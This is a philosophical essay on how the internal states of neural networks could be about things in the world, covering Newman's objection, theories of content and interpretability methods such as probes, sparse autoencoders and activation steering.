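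Lewis defends a stronger requirement, that words refer to the more natural candidates unless there is good reason for them not to. He holds that most classes of things are miscellaneous and only a minority, the natural ones, follow objective similarities and differences. Naturalness comes in degrees. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and metal things a more natural one than green things. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and a property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach it from them. The correct interpretation of a language best balances referring to natural things against making what its speakers say true. A theory can then be false again, because it may have no natural interpretation that makes it true.

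This requirement deals well with the elaborate version of the cat example, in which "cat" refers to different kinds of thing in different circumstances. It less clearly excludes a simple swap, since cherries are about as natural a kind as cats, and lamps are about as natural as cups. But the swap needs an odd relation, likeness*, to keep everything true. To exclude the swap, the requirement has to apply to relations as well as kinds, and likeness* would then fail it.

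In a network, however, it is often unclear which relation is the natural one. Rescaling a unit can change the distances without affecting the output, so the usual straight-line distance is not obviously more natural than the distance after rescaling. Kleiner (2024), in *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science*, reports two further objections, that scientists' views of what is natural change and that we may need more than structural knowledge to tell natural kinds from others. The first seems less serious, since Lewis means the similarities that actually exist, whatever scientists currently believe about them. The second amounts to saying that the reply works only by adding something to structure, which Lewis could accept.

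Naturalness also does not rule out close rivals. Lewis admits that some indeterminacy may remain, and mentions W. V. Quine's suggestion that "rabbit" could refer to undetached parts of rabbits. Being a cup and being cup-shaped seem to be similarly close rivals, so even if Lewis is right, his requirement may not determine whether the network was mistaken about the candle.

### Whether causes can anchor reference

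A simpler objection to the swap is that cups produce the state at (1, 1) and lamps do not. Similarly, cats influenced how we came to use the word "cat", and cherries presumably did not. If a state or a word can refer only to something with the right causal connection to it, the rearranged interpretations are wrong even though they make all the same sentences true.

Putnam replies that how the word "causes" refers is as much of a puzzle as how "cat" does. Suppose we add "cats cause people to say 'cat'" to our theory of the world. We can reinterpret "causes", just as we reinterpreted "on", to stand for a different relation that cherries do have to our use of "cat". The new sentence is then true, and "cat" still refers to cherries. Putnam calls the causal theory of reference "just adding more theory", a phrase Abbott and Hauser quote.

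Lewis thinks Putnam's reply rests on a misunderstanding of the proposal. The proposal requires a correct interpretation to assign "cat" to things with the right causal connection to the word. Making the sentence "'cat' refers to things with the right causal connection" true by changing what "causal connection" means is not enough. Lewis credits Michael Devitt with an earlier version of this answer. Lewis also explains that Putnam's reply can seem unbeatable because the challenger can always ask what gives the words of an answer their reference, and then ask the same about the next answer. Nobody can win a debate under those rules, but the first answer may still have been correct.

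Putnam presents the problem as one for realists who want a scientifically respectable account of reference, not for those who believe the mind grasps things by some mysterious power. Lewis objects that grasping a cat with a sixth sense wouldn't fix reference any better than holding her in one's hands, because if Putnam may reinterpret "causes", he may surely reinterpret "grasps" too.

Lewis's answer seems right, and the example of a network makes it easy to accept that causes can fix content without anyone describing them.

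Light travels from the cup to the camera, which produces an image file that leads to the activations at (1, 1). This happens whatever anyone means by "cause". Putnam's argument depends largely on the idea that speakers settle what their words refer to by what they say and intend, but a vision model has no theory of reference to reinterpret. The argument regains some force if a network's states have only the content that people assign to them, because the question is then how those people's words and thoughts refer.

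The answer shows only that causes could anchor reference. Lewis himself doubts that a purely causal theory is correct, which is why he relies on naturalness. Several causes are also candidates, since the light, the camera and the file all contribute to the state along with the cup. But whichever cause is the right one, it lies outside the pattern of relations among the network's states.

### Matches between specified relations

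Researchers who compare a network with a person specify which relations they are comparing, such as the distances between activations in a given layer and the differences that people report between colours, rather than claiming only that some relation or other has the right structure. A match between two specified relations can fail. Four stimuli have six distances, which can come in 720 orders, so two unrelated orders would agree completely only once in 720 times. If such matches were as easy to get as Newman's, any 93 items would have matched the human colour ratings perfectly, but the LAB colour space did not come close to doing so.

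Newman's objection applies again, however, if researchers choose the relation after seeing the data, and it grows stronger the more freely they can choose. If they may use any measure of distance, they can make any network match any person by defining the distance between two of the network's states as the difference the person reported between the corresponding stimuli. Picking the best of many layers, or fitting a transformation to human judgements, raises the same problem in a much weaker form. Testing on new stimuli guards against it, because researchers have to fix the relation before they know the answers. Claims that a network carries out a particular algorithm face a similar problem if researchers may pair its states with the algorithm's steps however they like.

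The relation is harder to specify when the structure is one of experience. Kleiner points out that people can tell each other which relation they mean, for example how alike two colours look. We cannot rely on this with animals, which have no suitable language, or with language models, which in his view do not use language as we do. If a theory assigns an abstract structure to such a system's experience, we may therefore learn only how many items the experience contains. Kleiner thinks integrated information theory has this problem, because it provides a way to calculate a structure for a system but no interpretation of that structure in terms of experience.

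Kleiner's solution is to require that a relation correspond to a real property of the experience, such as the experienced similarity of two shades, and that this property change along with the relation. A property that doesn't change with the relation might have nothing to do with it, even if both link the same number of items, since very different relations can do that. Suppose a theory includes a relation that holds between red and orange but not between red and blue. If a person's experience changes from red and orange to red and blue, the experienced similarity must disappear. If it changes to another pair that the relation links, the similarity must remain. Listing pairs cannot guarantee this, so the claim that experience has the relation is no longer trivial.

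Kleiner acknowledges that the condition has a limit. He describes changes through the symmetries of a relation and proves that a single relation with no symmetry cannot meet the condition. This is slightly awkward for structuralists such as Lyre, who need the structure of colour experience to be asymmetrical so that each colour has a unique place in it. But the condition applies to each relation separately, and several relations that each have symmetries may have no symmetry in common, so an asymmetrical structure can still qualify.

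Even a fully specified match does not rule out swapping cup and lamp, because the specified relations hold between states, not between states and the world. If every distance in the toy layer agreed perfectly with the differences a person reports, we could still reassign (1, 1) to lamps without changing any measurement. The match may still be evidence about content, since one good explanation of it would be that the person and the network respond to the same properties of the same objects. But that explanation depends on how objects affect the two systems, and it could be false even if the match held. And if the state at (1, 1) is about cups because photographs of cups produce it, it would still be about cups in a network whose distances did not match any person's reports.

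## What could fix content: causes, training history and use

If the relations among a network's states leave open what the states are about, something outside those relations must determine it. Philosophers have proposed the causes of a state, the history that shaped it, the system's use of it, and the practices of the people around the system. They developed most of these proposals with people and animals in mind. The proposals lead to quite different conclusions about an image classifier trained on photographs with labels such as "cup" and a text-only model, which is a language model whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text.

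### What causes a state

According to the simplest causal theories, a state represents whatever causes it. Informational theories are based instead on the reliable correlations that causes produce. Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke, and some cells early in human visual processing carry information about edges because edges in view make them fire. Both kinds of theory are meant to connect states to the world without assuming that anything already has content. They also rule out swapping cup and lamp in the toy layer.

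The main difficulty for causal theories is the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor raised in 1987. Landau and Keren illustrate it with a brain state that dogs usually cause. If a horse in poor light causes the same state, the person has presumably mistaken the horse for a dog. But the horse is then among the causes of the state, so a simple causal theory implies that the state represents "dog or horse in poor light" and that the person was right. The same reasoning turns every apparent mistake into a correct representation of something broader. The problem also arises for the classifier, since the cup-shaped candle would produce its "cup" state as a cup does.

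The image file and the light from the cup are also causes of that state. If a state represented whatever it correlated with most closely, the classifier's state would represent the pixels in the file, because the same pixels produce the same activations whether or not a cup was there.

One repair is to count only the correlations that hold in normal conditions. Dennis Stampe did this in 1977, according to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). Poor light is not normal, so the horse no longer counts. But a theorist must then explain which conditions are normal, and can't define them as those in which the state is correct, because that would presuppose content. Good light also doesn't help with the candle, which looks like a cup in any light. A causal theory therefore gives the classifier's state some content, but leaves open whether that content is cups, cup-shaped things or patterns of pixels.

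A text-only model has no camera, so its causal connection to cups is much less direct. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that such a model cannot connect words with the things they refer to. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders with the sort of thing the other would have said. The islander uses "coconut" to refer to coconuts, but the octopus has no way of connecting the signal with them.

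They also expected the octopus to fail if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models now often give plausible answers to such questions. That counts against the prediction, but it does not answer the main argument, because even perfect replies might not be about coconuts.

The vector grounding problem is the question of how the lists of numbers inside a language model could be about anything beyond text. Part of Coelho Mollo and Millière's answer is that things in the world help cause the text. People write about coconuts partly because they, or others they learned from, have dealt with coconuts. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. A model that learns from people's writing could be connected to uranium in the same indirect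 way.

This reply is promising, but it doesn't make the connection a reliable correlation. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, objects that words often occur when the things they refer to are absent, as in talk about the past, the future or fiction. A theorist who requires only a chain of testimony can accept this. But the people in the uranium example can already think about many things they have perceived, and they intend to talk about whatever others mean by "uranium". It is unclear whether a text-only model has anything that plays the same role.

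Training a model on images as well would not automatically solve the problem. It might link the model's state for the word "cup" to its state for pictures of cups, but a link between two internal states does not settle what either is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model's states to refer to the world. They do not claim that a model whose states refer to the world understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference would achieve without understanding. One answer is that it would give the model's states conditions under which they are true or false, whether or not the model understands them.

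### What a state is for

In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed teleosemantic theories, which allow for mistakes by tying content to function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why hearts evolved. Similarly, a state represents whatever its function is to indicate or to help the animal respond to. In classical versions, this function comes from the evolutionary and developmental history of the animal's kind.

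A frog snaps its tongue at small black things that fly past. A pellet can trigger the same brain state as a fly, so on a simple causal theory, the state also represents pellets. But pellets did not feed the frog's ancestors. The disposition to snap persisted because enough of the small black things were flies. The state therefore represents flies, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

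A state can even be wrong most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals may often react as if a predator were near when none is, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. If leaves in the wind trigger nine out of ten alarms, the state correlates poorly with predators, but predators still explain why the animals evolved it.

History does not always determine a single content. Flies helped the frogs survive because flies were nutritious, so one could equally say that the state represents food. A frog that swallows a nutritious beetle has made a mistake if the state represents flies, but not if it represents food.

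The best-known objection concerns creatures without a history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. Swampman would say "cup" when shown a cup, and everything inside him would work as it does in the original. But neither evolution nor learning shaped his states, so on classical teleosemantics they represent nothing. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but responds that they can acquire it as Swampman deals with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure.

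A network could be in the same position. Suppose a random number generator happens to produce exactly the weights, or connection strengths, of a trained classifier. Nobody will ever come across such a case, since even a tiny network of 1,000 weights with 256 possible values each would be matched only about once in 10²⁴⁰⁸ attempts. The two networks would give the same outputs and have the same activation spaces, but on this theory only the trained one has a history that could give its states a function. An ordinary copy of a trained network also has such a history, because its weights result from the training. The randomly generated network might gain a function too, if an engineer tested it and kept it because it recognised cups.

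*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats training as a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the training error. This applies easily to the classifier, whose training favoured weights that made its outputs match the labels, but it is less clear that the resulting function is to detect cups. A frog gets no food from snapping at a pellet, but if the labellers had mistaken a candle for a cup, answering "cup" would have reduced the classifier's error just as much as it did for a real cup. The training history therefore supports "things that people label as cups" at least as well as "cups". A defender could reply that the labels also have a function, which is to mark cups, so labelling a candle "cup" is a mistake. But then the content of the network's state depends partly on what the labellers were trying to do.

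For a text-only model, *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) requires a function that involves the world, including some mapping between an internal state and an external state of affairs. Such a function is hard to find in the first stage of training, in which the task is usually to predict missing words. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that predicting the next word is a function within language. They think later training, in which people judge the model's answers, can add a function that involves the world.

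### Correspondences that the system uses

Anders Søgaard answered the octopus argument by appealing to structure. The islanders use signals for similar things in similar ways, so the octopus could develop an internal structure that corresponds to the structure of things on the islands. If that correspondence is enough for content, the octopus can represent coconuts without encountering one. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a study in which Søgaard and two colleagues found matching structures in 12 models trained only on text and 14 trained only on images.

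Newman showed that structural correspondences are easy to find, which is a problem for theories that base content on them. Williams gives the example of a frog's brain in which distances in activation space happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog would not represent the asteroids, because the match has nothing to do with how the frog lives. Most philosophers who base content on structure therefore require an exploited correspondence, a structural match that the system uses and that helps explain why it succeeds at its task.

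The standard example is the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected, so they tend to be active together, and the pattern of connections corresponds to the layout of the surroundings. In several models of how rats plan a route, the rat activates these cells without moving and uses their connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If the connections did not match the layout, the rat would choose worse routes. Theories of exploited correspondence aim to explain how such map-like states represent, without implying that everything represents everything else with the same structure.

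Williams draws on Shea's work to divide the requirement into two tests, causal sensitivity and success relevance. Causal sensitivity means that later processing responds to the internal relation. Suppose neurons differ slightly in colour, and someone pairs them with objects so that the differences in colour mirror a relation among the objects. Nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons, so the match plays no part in what the brain does.

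A classifier's distances can also go unused. In the toy layer, the rule that outputs "lamp" whenever the upright number exceeds 3 doesn't use the distance from cup to bowl, which only the researcher calculates. A network that labelled each photograph by finding the closest stored example would use such distances. Experiments that add one activation pattern to another suggest that processing in some language models responds to the direction and distance between states, but Williams stresses that each relation needs its own test.

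Success relevance means that the system succeeds because its internal relations match those particular external ones. This is harder to establish, because internal relations that match one structure often match another too. For example, a child might learn a song that names the stations on a railway line in order. The list she has learned also matches the line, but whether she sings the song correctly depends only on how well her list matches the song.

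### Colours or colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) found a match between text-only models and human colour space that may be a by-product of this kind. They used 18 common English colour terms and data from 51 people who had named 330 colour chips. For each term, they averaged the positions in LAB colour space of the chips people had given that name. They then gave three small language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, sentences such as "the skirt is red", with each colour term in turn, and averaged the activations for each term.

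Eighteen terms form 153 pairs. The researchers tested whether the models and LAB rank these pairs in the same order of similarity, for example whether both treat red and orange as more alike than red and green. They used Kendall's τ, the share of such comparisons on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. For the sentences with identical wording, BERT's best layer scored 0.24. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on 62 per cent of the comparisons, where chance would give 50. The match is modest, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours.

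Much simpler methods also partly matched colour space. fastText, which assigns each word a fixed list of numbers based on the contexts it appears in, scored 0.23. Counts of which words occur within three places of a colour term scored 0.17, although counts over shorter distances gave no significant match. When Abdou and colleagues trained a linear map to predict LAB positions, BERT did only slightly better than the counts. Colour terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched colour space less well, and terms that describe a wider variety of things matched it better.

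These results fit Williams's proposed explanation. The models' states may match the statistics of colour words, which match the colours because people use "red" and "orange" in similar contexts. If a model succeeds because of the match with the words, its match with the colours is a side effect. The data don't prove this, since a system could also use word statistics as evidence about colours. Abdou and colleagues cite studies in which people blind from birth had a striking grasp of which colours are alike. Presumably they learned much of this from what others said, yet nobody concludes that they can think only about colour words.

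### When Poland moves its capital

Which match explains a model's success depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news, so most still write that the capital is Warsaw. Nobody retrains the model, so nothing inside it changes, and it answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. It has failed if its task is to name capitals, but succeeded if its task is to produce the most probable next word, because people are still most likely to write "Warsaw".

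Williams follows Shea in looking at the history that stabilised the behaviour to decide how to describe the task. If we instead chose whichever description seemed more useful, the content would depend on our choice. Catching flies preserved the frog's disposition to snap, so catching a fly counts as success. For a language model, the corresponding history is its training.

In the first stage of training, the model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Whether a sentence is true affects these adjustments only through what people write. If the most common way to finish a sentence is false, training strengthens the model's tendency to finish it that way. The task of a model with only this training is therefore to predict text, and its answer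 "Warsaw" still succeeds at that task after the move.

Many models are then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, often by how helpful, honest and harmless they are. A second network learns to predict these preferences, and its scores guide further training of the language model. If raters reject an answer because it is false, its falsity is part of why the model becomes less likely to give such answers. Williams concludes that these models can have tasks that include tracking the truth. Answering "Warsaw" after the move would then be a mistake.

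The contrast seems right in principle, but raters can reward only what they believe to be true. A falsehood that convinces every rater earns the same reward as a truth, just as a candle labelled "cup" did in the classifier's training. One might therefore describe the model's task as giving answers that raters accept. The better the raters check the facts, the stronger the case for describing the task as giving true answers.

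Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that feedback can give models functions that involve the world, and suggest that instructions can do so temporarily. For example, if a model is given a few colour names with their correct numerical codes and is asked for the code of another colour, it can succeed or fail at a task about colours. Since its weights do not change, this function lasts only as long as the exchange.

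Even a model trained only to predict text may represent real capitals as an intermediate step. Suppose it has to continue a text by someone who knows little geography. It could start from the correct capital and then adjust for the mistakes such a writer would make, or it could rely only on which names tend to occur together. Knowing the model's overall task is not enough to determine which method it uses.

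Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model uses real geography or word statistics. It uses cases where the two diverge, such as Australia, whose capital is Canberra but whose name may occur more often with "Sydney". Researchers would alter the model's activations so that their structure matched the true capitals more closely, and separately so that it matched the word statistics more closely. If the model uses real geography, the first change should improve performance more than the second in at least one layer. Better performance means giving the actual text a higher probability for a model trained only on prediction, and giving more true answers for one trained on feedback.

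Chen and colleagues carried out part of this test. They shifted activations for city names away from the values that fitted the cities' real coordinates, and two language models became worse at naming the right country. But they didn't make a comparable change to the activations' match with word statistics. They also scored the answers by whether they were true, although the models had learned only to predict text.

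### Whether structural content explains anything

One could object that even if a model passes these tests, the content of its representations doesn't help explain its behavior. The activations for "Poland" and the connections that follow them are enough to explain why the model outputs "Warsaw". They would have the same effects if Poland did not exist, so the correspondence with real capitals seems to add nothing to the explanation.

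A correspondence between a model's states and the world helps if we want to explain why the model's answers are right, rather than why it gives them. We can describe a key's shape and explain how it will move when turned without mentioning a lock, but to explain why it opens one door and not another, we have to compare it with the locks. Likewise, a model's activations explain each answer it gives about capitals, but not why the answers are right for country after country. A correspondence between its states and the capitals could explain that, especially if weakening the correspondence makes the answers worse.

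This reply works only for correspondences that explain success. If word statistics explain a model's predictions equally well, the correspondence with capitals adds nothing to the explanation, as the objection claims. A critic could also accept the explanation but ask why we should call the correspondence content. The usual answer is that doing so lets us distinguish failures in which a state misrepresents the world from failures in which the system uses a correct state badly. Whether that is a good enough reason depends partly on how we choose to use the word "content".

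Convergence between models does not meet these conditions, and Landau and Keren argue that measuring it cannot resolve the disjunction problem. They want researchers to identify which states carry content, how those states contribute to success and failure, and how later processing uses them. Without such work, they say, the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. They also question whether it makes sense to assess a model's representations apart from any task.

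### The people around the system

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think it is a mistake to look for content mainly in a network's computations. They compare this to examining the atoms in a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable. The bill's value depends on how people treat it, and Cappelen and Dever think the content of an AI system similarly depends on its surroundings, including the people who make and use it. Philosophers developed such views, called externalist, to explain how people can refer to things that their own internal states do not single out, for example by using a word as others in their community use it. Cappelen and Dever hope the same approach will let us interpret networks whose calculations are too complicated to follow.

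The main example in *Making AI Intelligible* is an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which gives a woman called Lucie a score of 550 when she applies for a mortgage. SmartCredit learned from old cases that human assessors had scored. With different training data, the same starting program could have learned to estimate people's political views or favourite films. On an externalist view, the score is about Lucie's creditworthiness partly because SmartCredit learned from the assessors' scores, even if no single stage of the calculation means anything we can express.

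Externalism also allows for mistakes. Suppose a network has learned to recognise stop signs, but answers "no" when a sign has a few pieces of coloured tape on it. It may have learned to respond to some complicated property that the stop signs in its training photographs had and this sign lacks. If the network represents that property, its answer is correct. But if its content depends on its connections to stop signs and to its users, it represents stop signs and its answer is wrong. Similarly, if people built the classifier to find cups and use it for that, its output "cup" is wrong for the candle.

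Cappelen and Dever argue that existing theories of content fit humans too closely. A person's visual state may represent a snake because her species evolved among dangerous snakes, but AI systems did not evolve in that way. Cappelen and Dever propose keeping the general pattern of these theories and dropping the details that apply only to people. To decide which details to drop, they suggest choosing the theory that gives us, the interpreters, the most knowledge.

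The main difficulty is that the resulting content may belong more to us than to the system. We say that a calculator "says" 783, though few people think the calculator means anything by it. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that they have not refuted a sceptic who sees all talk of AI content this way. They could answer that the meanings of people's words also depend on a community and are still real. But if a principle selects contents by what is useful for interpreters to know, it is harder to see those contents as independent of the interpreters' interests.

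Their approach also deals more directly with outputs than with the states inside a network. Cappelen and Dever say that it reveals nothing about the internal reasoning that might have produced Lucie's score. So we may learn from it that the output "cup" is about cups without learning what the point (1, 1) represents. A text-only model's outputs are easier to interpret because they seem to have the same content as ordinary sentences. If they do, "Warsaw" refers to the city whether the model learned only from text or also from human feedback.

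### Different verdicts on the same network

The table gives the verdict that follows most naturally from each kind of theory, though some theorists would defend different verdicts. For exploited correspondence, it uses the version that Shea and Williams favour, in which history helps determine what counts as success.

| Theory | Image classifier | Duplicate with lucky weights | Text-only model trained on prediction | The same model after human feedback |
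|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal or informational | Whatever produces its "cup" state, including the candle | The same | Words, and other things only through what people write | Much the same |
| Teleosemantic | Cups, or things that people label as cups | Nothing yet | Words that are likely to come next | Also facts, if the feedback favoured truth |
| Exploited correspondence | Likenesses between objects, if it uses the distances | Nothing yet | Word statistics, or the world if the model uses that match | The world, if the model uses that match, which is more likely than before |
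| Externalist | Cups, in its outputs | Cups, in its outputs, once people use it to find cups | What its output words ordinarily mean | The same |

Suppose researchers compare every activation in the trained classifier and its lucky duplicate, all the distances between activations, and how each network responds to every change they can make, and find no difference. On a simple causal theory, the two networks' states represent the same things, but on a teleosemantic theory only the trained network's states represent anything. When both networks answer "cup" to the candle, a causal theorist may count both answers as correct. An externalist will count the trained network's answer as a mistake, and the duplicate's too if people have started using it to find cups.

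The theories also disagree about the text-only model trained on prediction. If Poland moved its capital and the model still answered "Warsaw", a teleosemantic theorist could call the answer a successful prediction of what people write, while an externalist could call it a false statement about Poland. They might still agree about every activation in the model, how its training worked, what people still write and where the Polish government now sits.

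## Evidence from interpretability: reading and changing internal states

Theories of content disagree about which facts determine what a state represents, but in most of them it matters what information the state carries and whether later processing uses it. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, look for facts of this kind. They train small models to predict properties from a network's activations, break activations into simpler components and label them, and change activations to see how the output changes. A paper's claim that a network "represents" cups or capital cities usually rests on some combination of these methods.

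### Reading a property with a probe

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. To train a probe to detect cups, they would run the network on many photographs, record the activations in one layer and label each photograph according to whether it shows a cup. They would then adjust the probe, leaving the network unchanged, until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, and test it on new photographs.

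A linear probe multiplies each unit's activity by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the toy layer, where the cup is at (1, 1), the bowl at (4, 1) and the lamp at (1, 5), a probe with both weights set to 1 produces totals of 2, 5 and 6. With a threshold of 3.5, it can pick out the cup as the only object with a total below the threshold. A nonlinear probe has its own layer of units and can detect more complicated patterns.

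If a probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the property, but a powerful probe may have learned much of the task itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. Suppose researchers toss a coin for each kind of object and train the same probe to report the results. Nothing in the network's training could have made it encode the coin tosses, so the probe can only memorise which kinds of object were assigned heads. If it scores 95 per cent at identifying cups and 93 per cent at reporting coin tosses, we can infer little about the network from its success with cups.

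An untrained network provides another baseline. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, gave small networks strings of 32 binary digits. One task was to report a particular digit. A linear probe could read that digit off the second-to-last layer with at least 98 per cent accuracy even before training, because the network's random connections passed the information along.

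A network may not use even the information it has learned to extract. A probe could tell the cup from the bowl in the toy layer, although the rule that outputs "lamp" ignores the difference between them. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain that many researchers still prefer linear probes because they assume that whatever a linear probe can read from a layer is also readily available to the next layer. On that assumption, linear decodability is a reasonable guide to what information the network could use, but it does not show whether the network uses it.

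How strongly a property shows up in the activations is also a poor guide to its importance. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report a single digit and whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both tasks perfectly, and each answer mattered equally to their output, yet the single digit accounted for far more of the variation in the activations. When the researchers plotted the two directions in which the activations varied most, the points formed two clusters according to the single digit, and the other property was hardly visible. The gap narrowed but did not close when they trained the networks on the harder task first. A researcher who looked only at the main directions, or compared tables of distances, could easily conclude that the network had learned only one task.

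### Breaking activations into features

Researchers can only train a probe for a property they have already thought of. With sparse autoencoders, now a standard tool for studying language and vision models, they can search for the components of a representation without listing properties in advance. Researchers turned to them because single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network encodes more properties than it has units by giving each property a direction in activation space that overlaps slightly with the others.

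A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a list of directions, usually many more than the layer has units. It gives each direction dᵢ a score sᵢ of zero or more for a given activation pattern x, then tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions in proportion to their scores. In its basic form, training makes the following quantity as small as possible over many patterns:

‖x − Σ sᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ sᵢ

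The squared term measures how far the rebuilt pattern is from the real one. The sum of the scores is a penalty that pushes the autoencoder to use few directions for each pattern, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the highest scores. Researchers usually call the resulting directions features.

Suppose a layer with two units has the activation pattern (3, 4), and all directions have a length of 1. An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild the pattern exactly with scores of 3 and 4, which add up to 7. A second autoencoder that also has the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it with a single score of 5, which lowers the penalty because the penalty grows with the sum of the scores. The first autoencoder therefore finds two features in this state and the second finds one, although the network is the same.

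Researchers find more or fewer features, some broad and some narrow, depending on the settings they use. They call this problem feature splitting. Williams and colleagues point out that nobody has a principled way to choose between the results, but they doubt that there must be one correct set. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level, and the best way to divide up a network may likewise depend on whether we want to predict its behaviour, control it or detect deception. This seems right about explanation, but it is harder to accept if we want to infer a state's content from its features, because the content would then seem to depend on what the researcher wanted to know.

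The features an autoencoder finds also depend partly on chance. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained two autoencoders on each of six vision models, differing only in their random starting points. Depending on the model, the second autoencoder found a similar direction for between 50 and 84 per cent of the first one's features. The test was lenient, since directions up to 60 degrees apart counted as similar, yet about half of the features in some models still had no counterpart. The autoencoders' reconstructions also left out between 10 and 29 per cent of the variation in the activations, which may include information the models use.

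### From strong examples to a label

An autoencoder finds directions but doesn't name them, so people usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that give it the highest scores. If nine high-scoring photographs all show dogs, the labels "dog" and "dog-like texture" fit equally well, because all nine also contain dog-like fur. For a language model, the highest-scoring inputs would be passages of text, and passages about dogs nearly always contain the word "dog", so the feature might stand for the animal or for the word. In a model that handles both images and text, a feature could respond to the animal, the texture or the word.

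Researchers can distinguish between these labels by using cases where one property occurs without the others. A bronze statue of a dog has the shape without the fur, a close-up of a coat may show fur without a dog, and a sign that reads "dog" has only the word. The strongest examples rarely include such cases because they tend to be typical, with everything associated with dogs occurring together.

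In a May 2026 study, Colin and colleagues measured how well people can interpret features. They compared two vision models trained on labelled photographs with four "foundation" models, which learned from much larger collections and serve many purposes. For each of 559 photographs, they selected the three features that mattered most to a model's classification. Participants saw nine photographs that activated a feature strongly, heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active, and a computer-generated image designed to activate it as strongly as possible. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

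| Model | Trained on labels | Location score (chance 50, maximum 100) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) | Features stable across random starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | yes | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 | 80% |
| ViT-S (smaller) | yes | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 | 65% |
| CLIP | no | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 | 50% |
| DINOv3 | no | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 | 51% |
| SigLIP | no | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 | 77% |
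| DINOv2 | no | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 | 84% |

People could locate the features of every model much better than chance. But all four foundation models scored lower on both location and description than ViT-B, a model of the same size trained with labels. People were more confident about DINOv2's features than about any other model's, yet they located them worst and agreed least about what they were, so confidence can mislead people who label features by eye. DINOv2's features were also the most stable, so people may not be able to name a direction even when autoencoders find it reliably.

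These scores were higher when features were active in small, well-defined parts of a picture, but the models' accuracy at classifying photographs did not predict them. People also tended to locate features more easily in models whose geometry resembled people's THINGS judgements, with a correlation of 0.84. Agreement about finer differences between pictures had no clear relationship with how easily people located features. All of these correlations are uncertain because they are based on only six models.

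A high location score does not show that a label is correct, because someone who thinks a feature stands for "dog" and someone who thinks it stands for "dog fur" will click on the same part of most photographs. The written descriptions are harder to score because there is no independent record of what a feature stands for. Colin and colleagues used a vision-language model to measure how well each description fitted the strongest examples, but acknowledge that this cannot show whether the description captures the feature. One feature in their paper could be "stingray" or "stingray's bulging eyes". Small crops around the most active regions generally favour more specific labels, but looking at more stingrays cannot show whether the feature responds to the eyes or to something that always appears with them.

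A low score is also ambiguous. The feature may not match any concept people have, or it may just be spread across a scene in a way that nine pictures don't make clear.

### Changing a state

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information in a state by intervening on the state and seeing how later processing and output change. Williams describes an experiment that Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick published in 2024. They gave language models prompts that stated the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the models added a particular vector (a list of numbers) to their current activations, which made the output "Warsaw" instead of "Poland".

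The researchers then added the vector from the Polish case to activations for other countries. This could change the model's output from "China" to "Beijing", or from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". For example, suppose Poland is at (5, 2) and Warsaw is at (6, 5) in a two-dimensional space. The vector from country to capital is then (1, 3). If China is at (2, 4) and Beijing is at (3, 7), the model can find both capitals by adding the same vector.

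The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. In many of the others, it moved the right capital up the model's ranking of possible next words, but not to the top. The method worked more often for some other tasks, such as turning verbs into the past tense.

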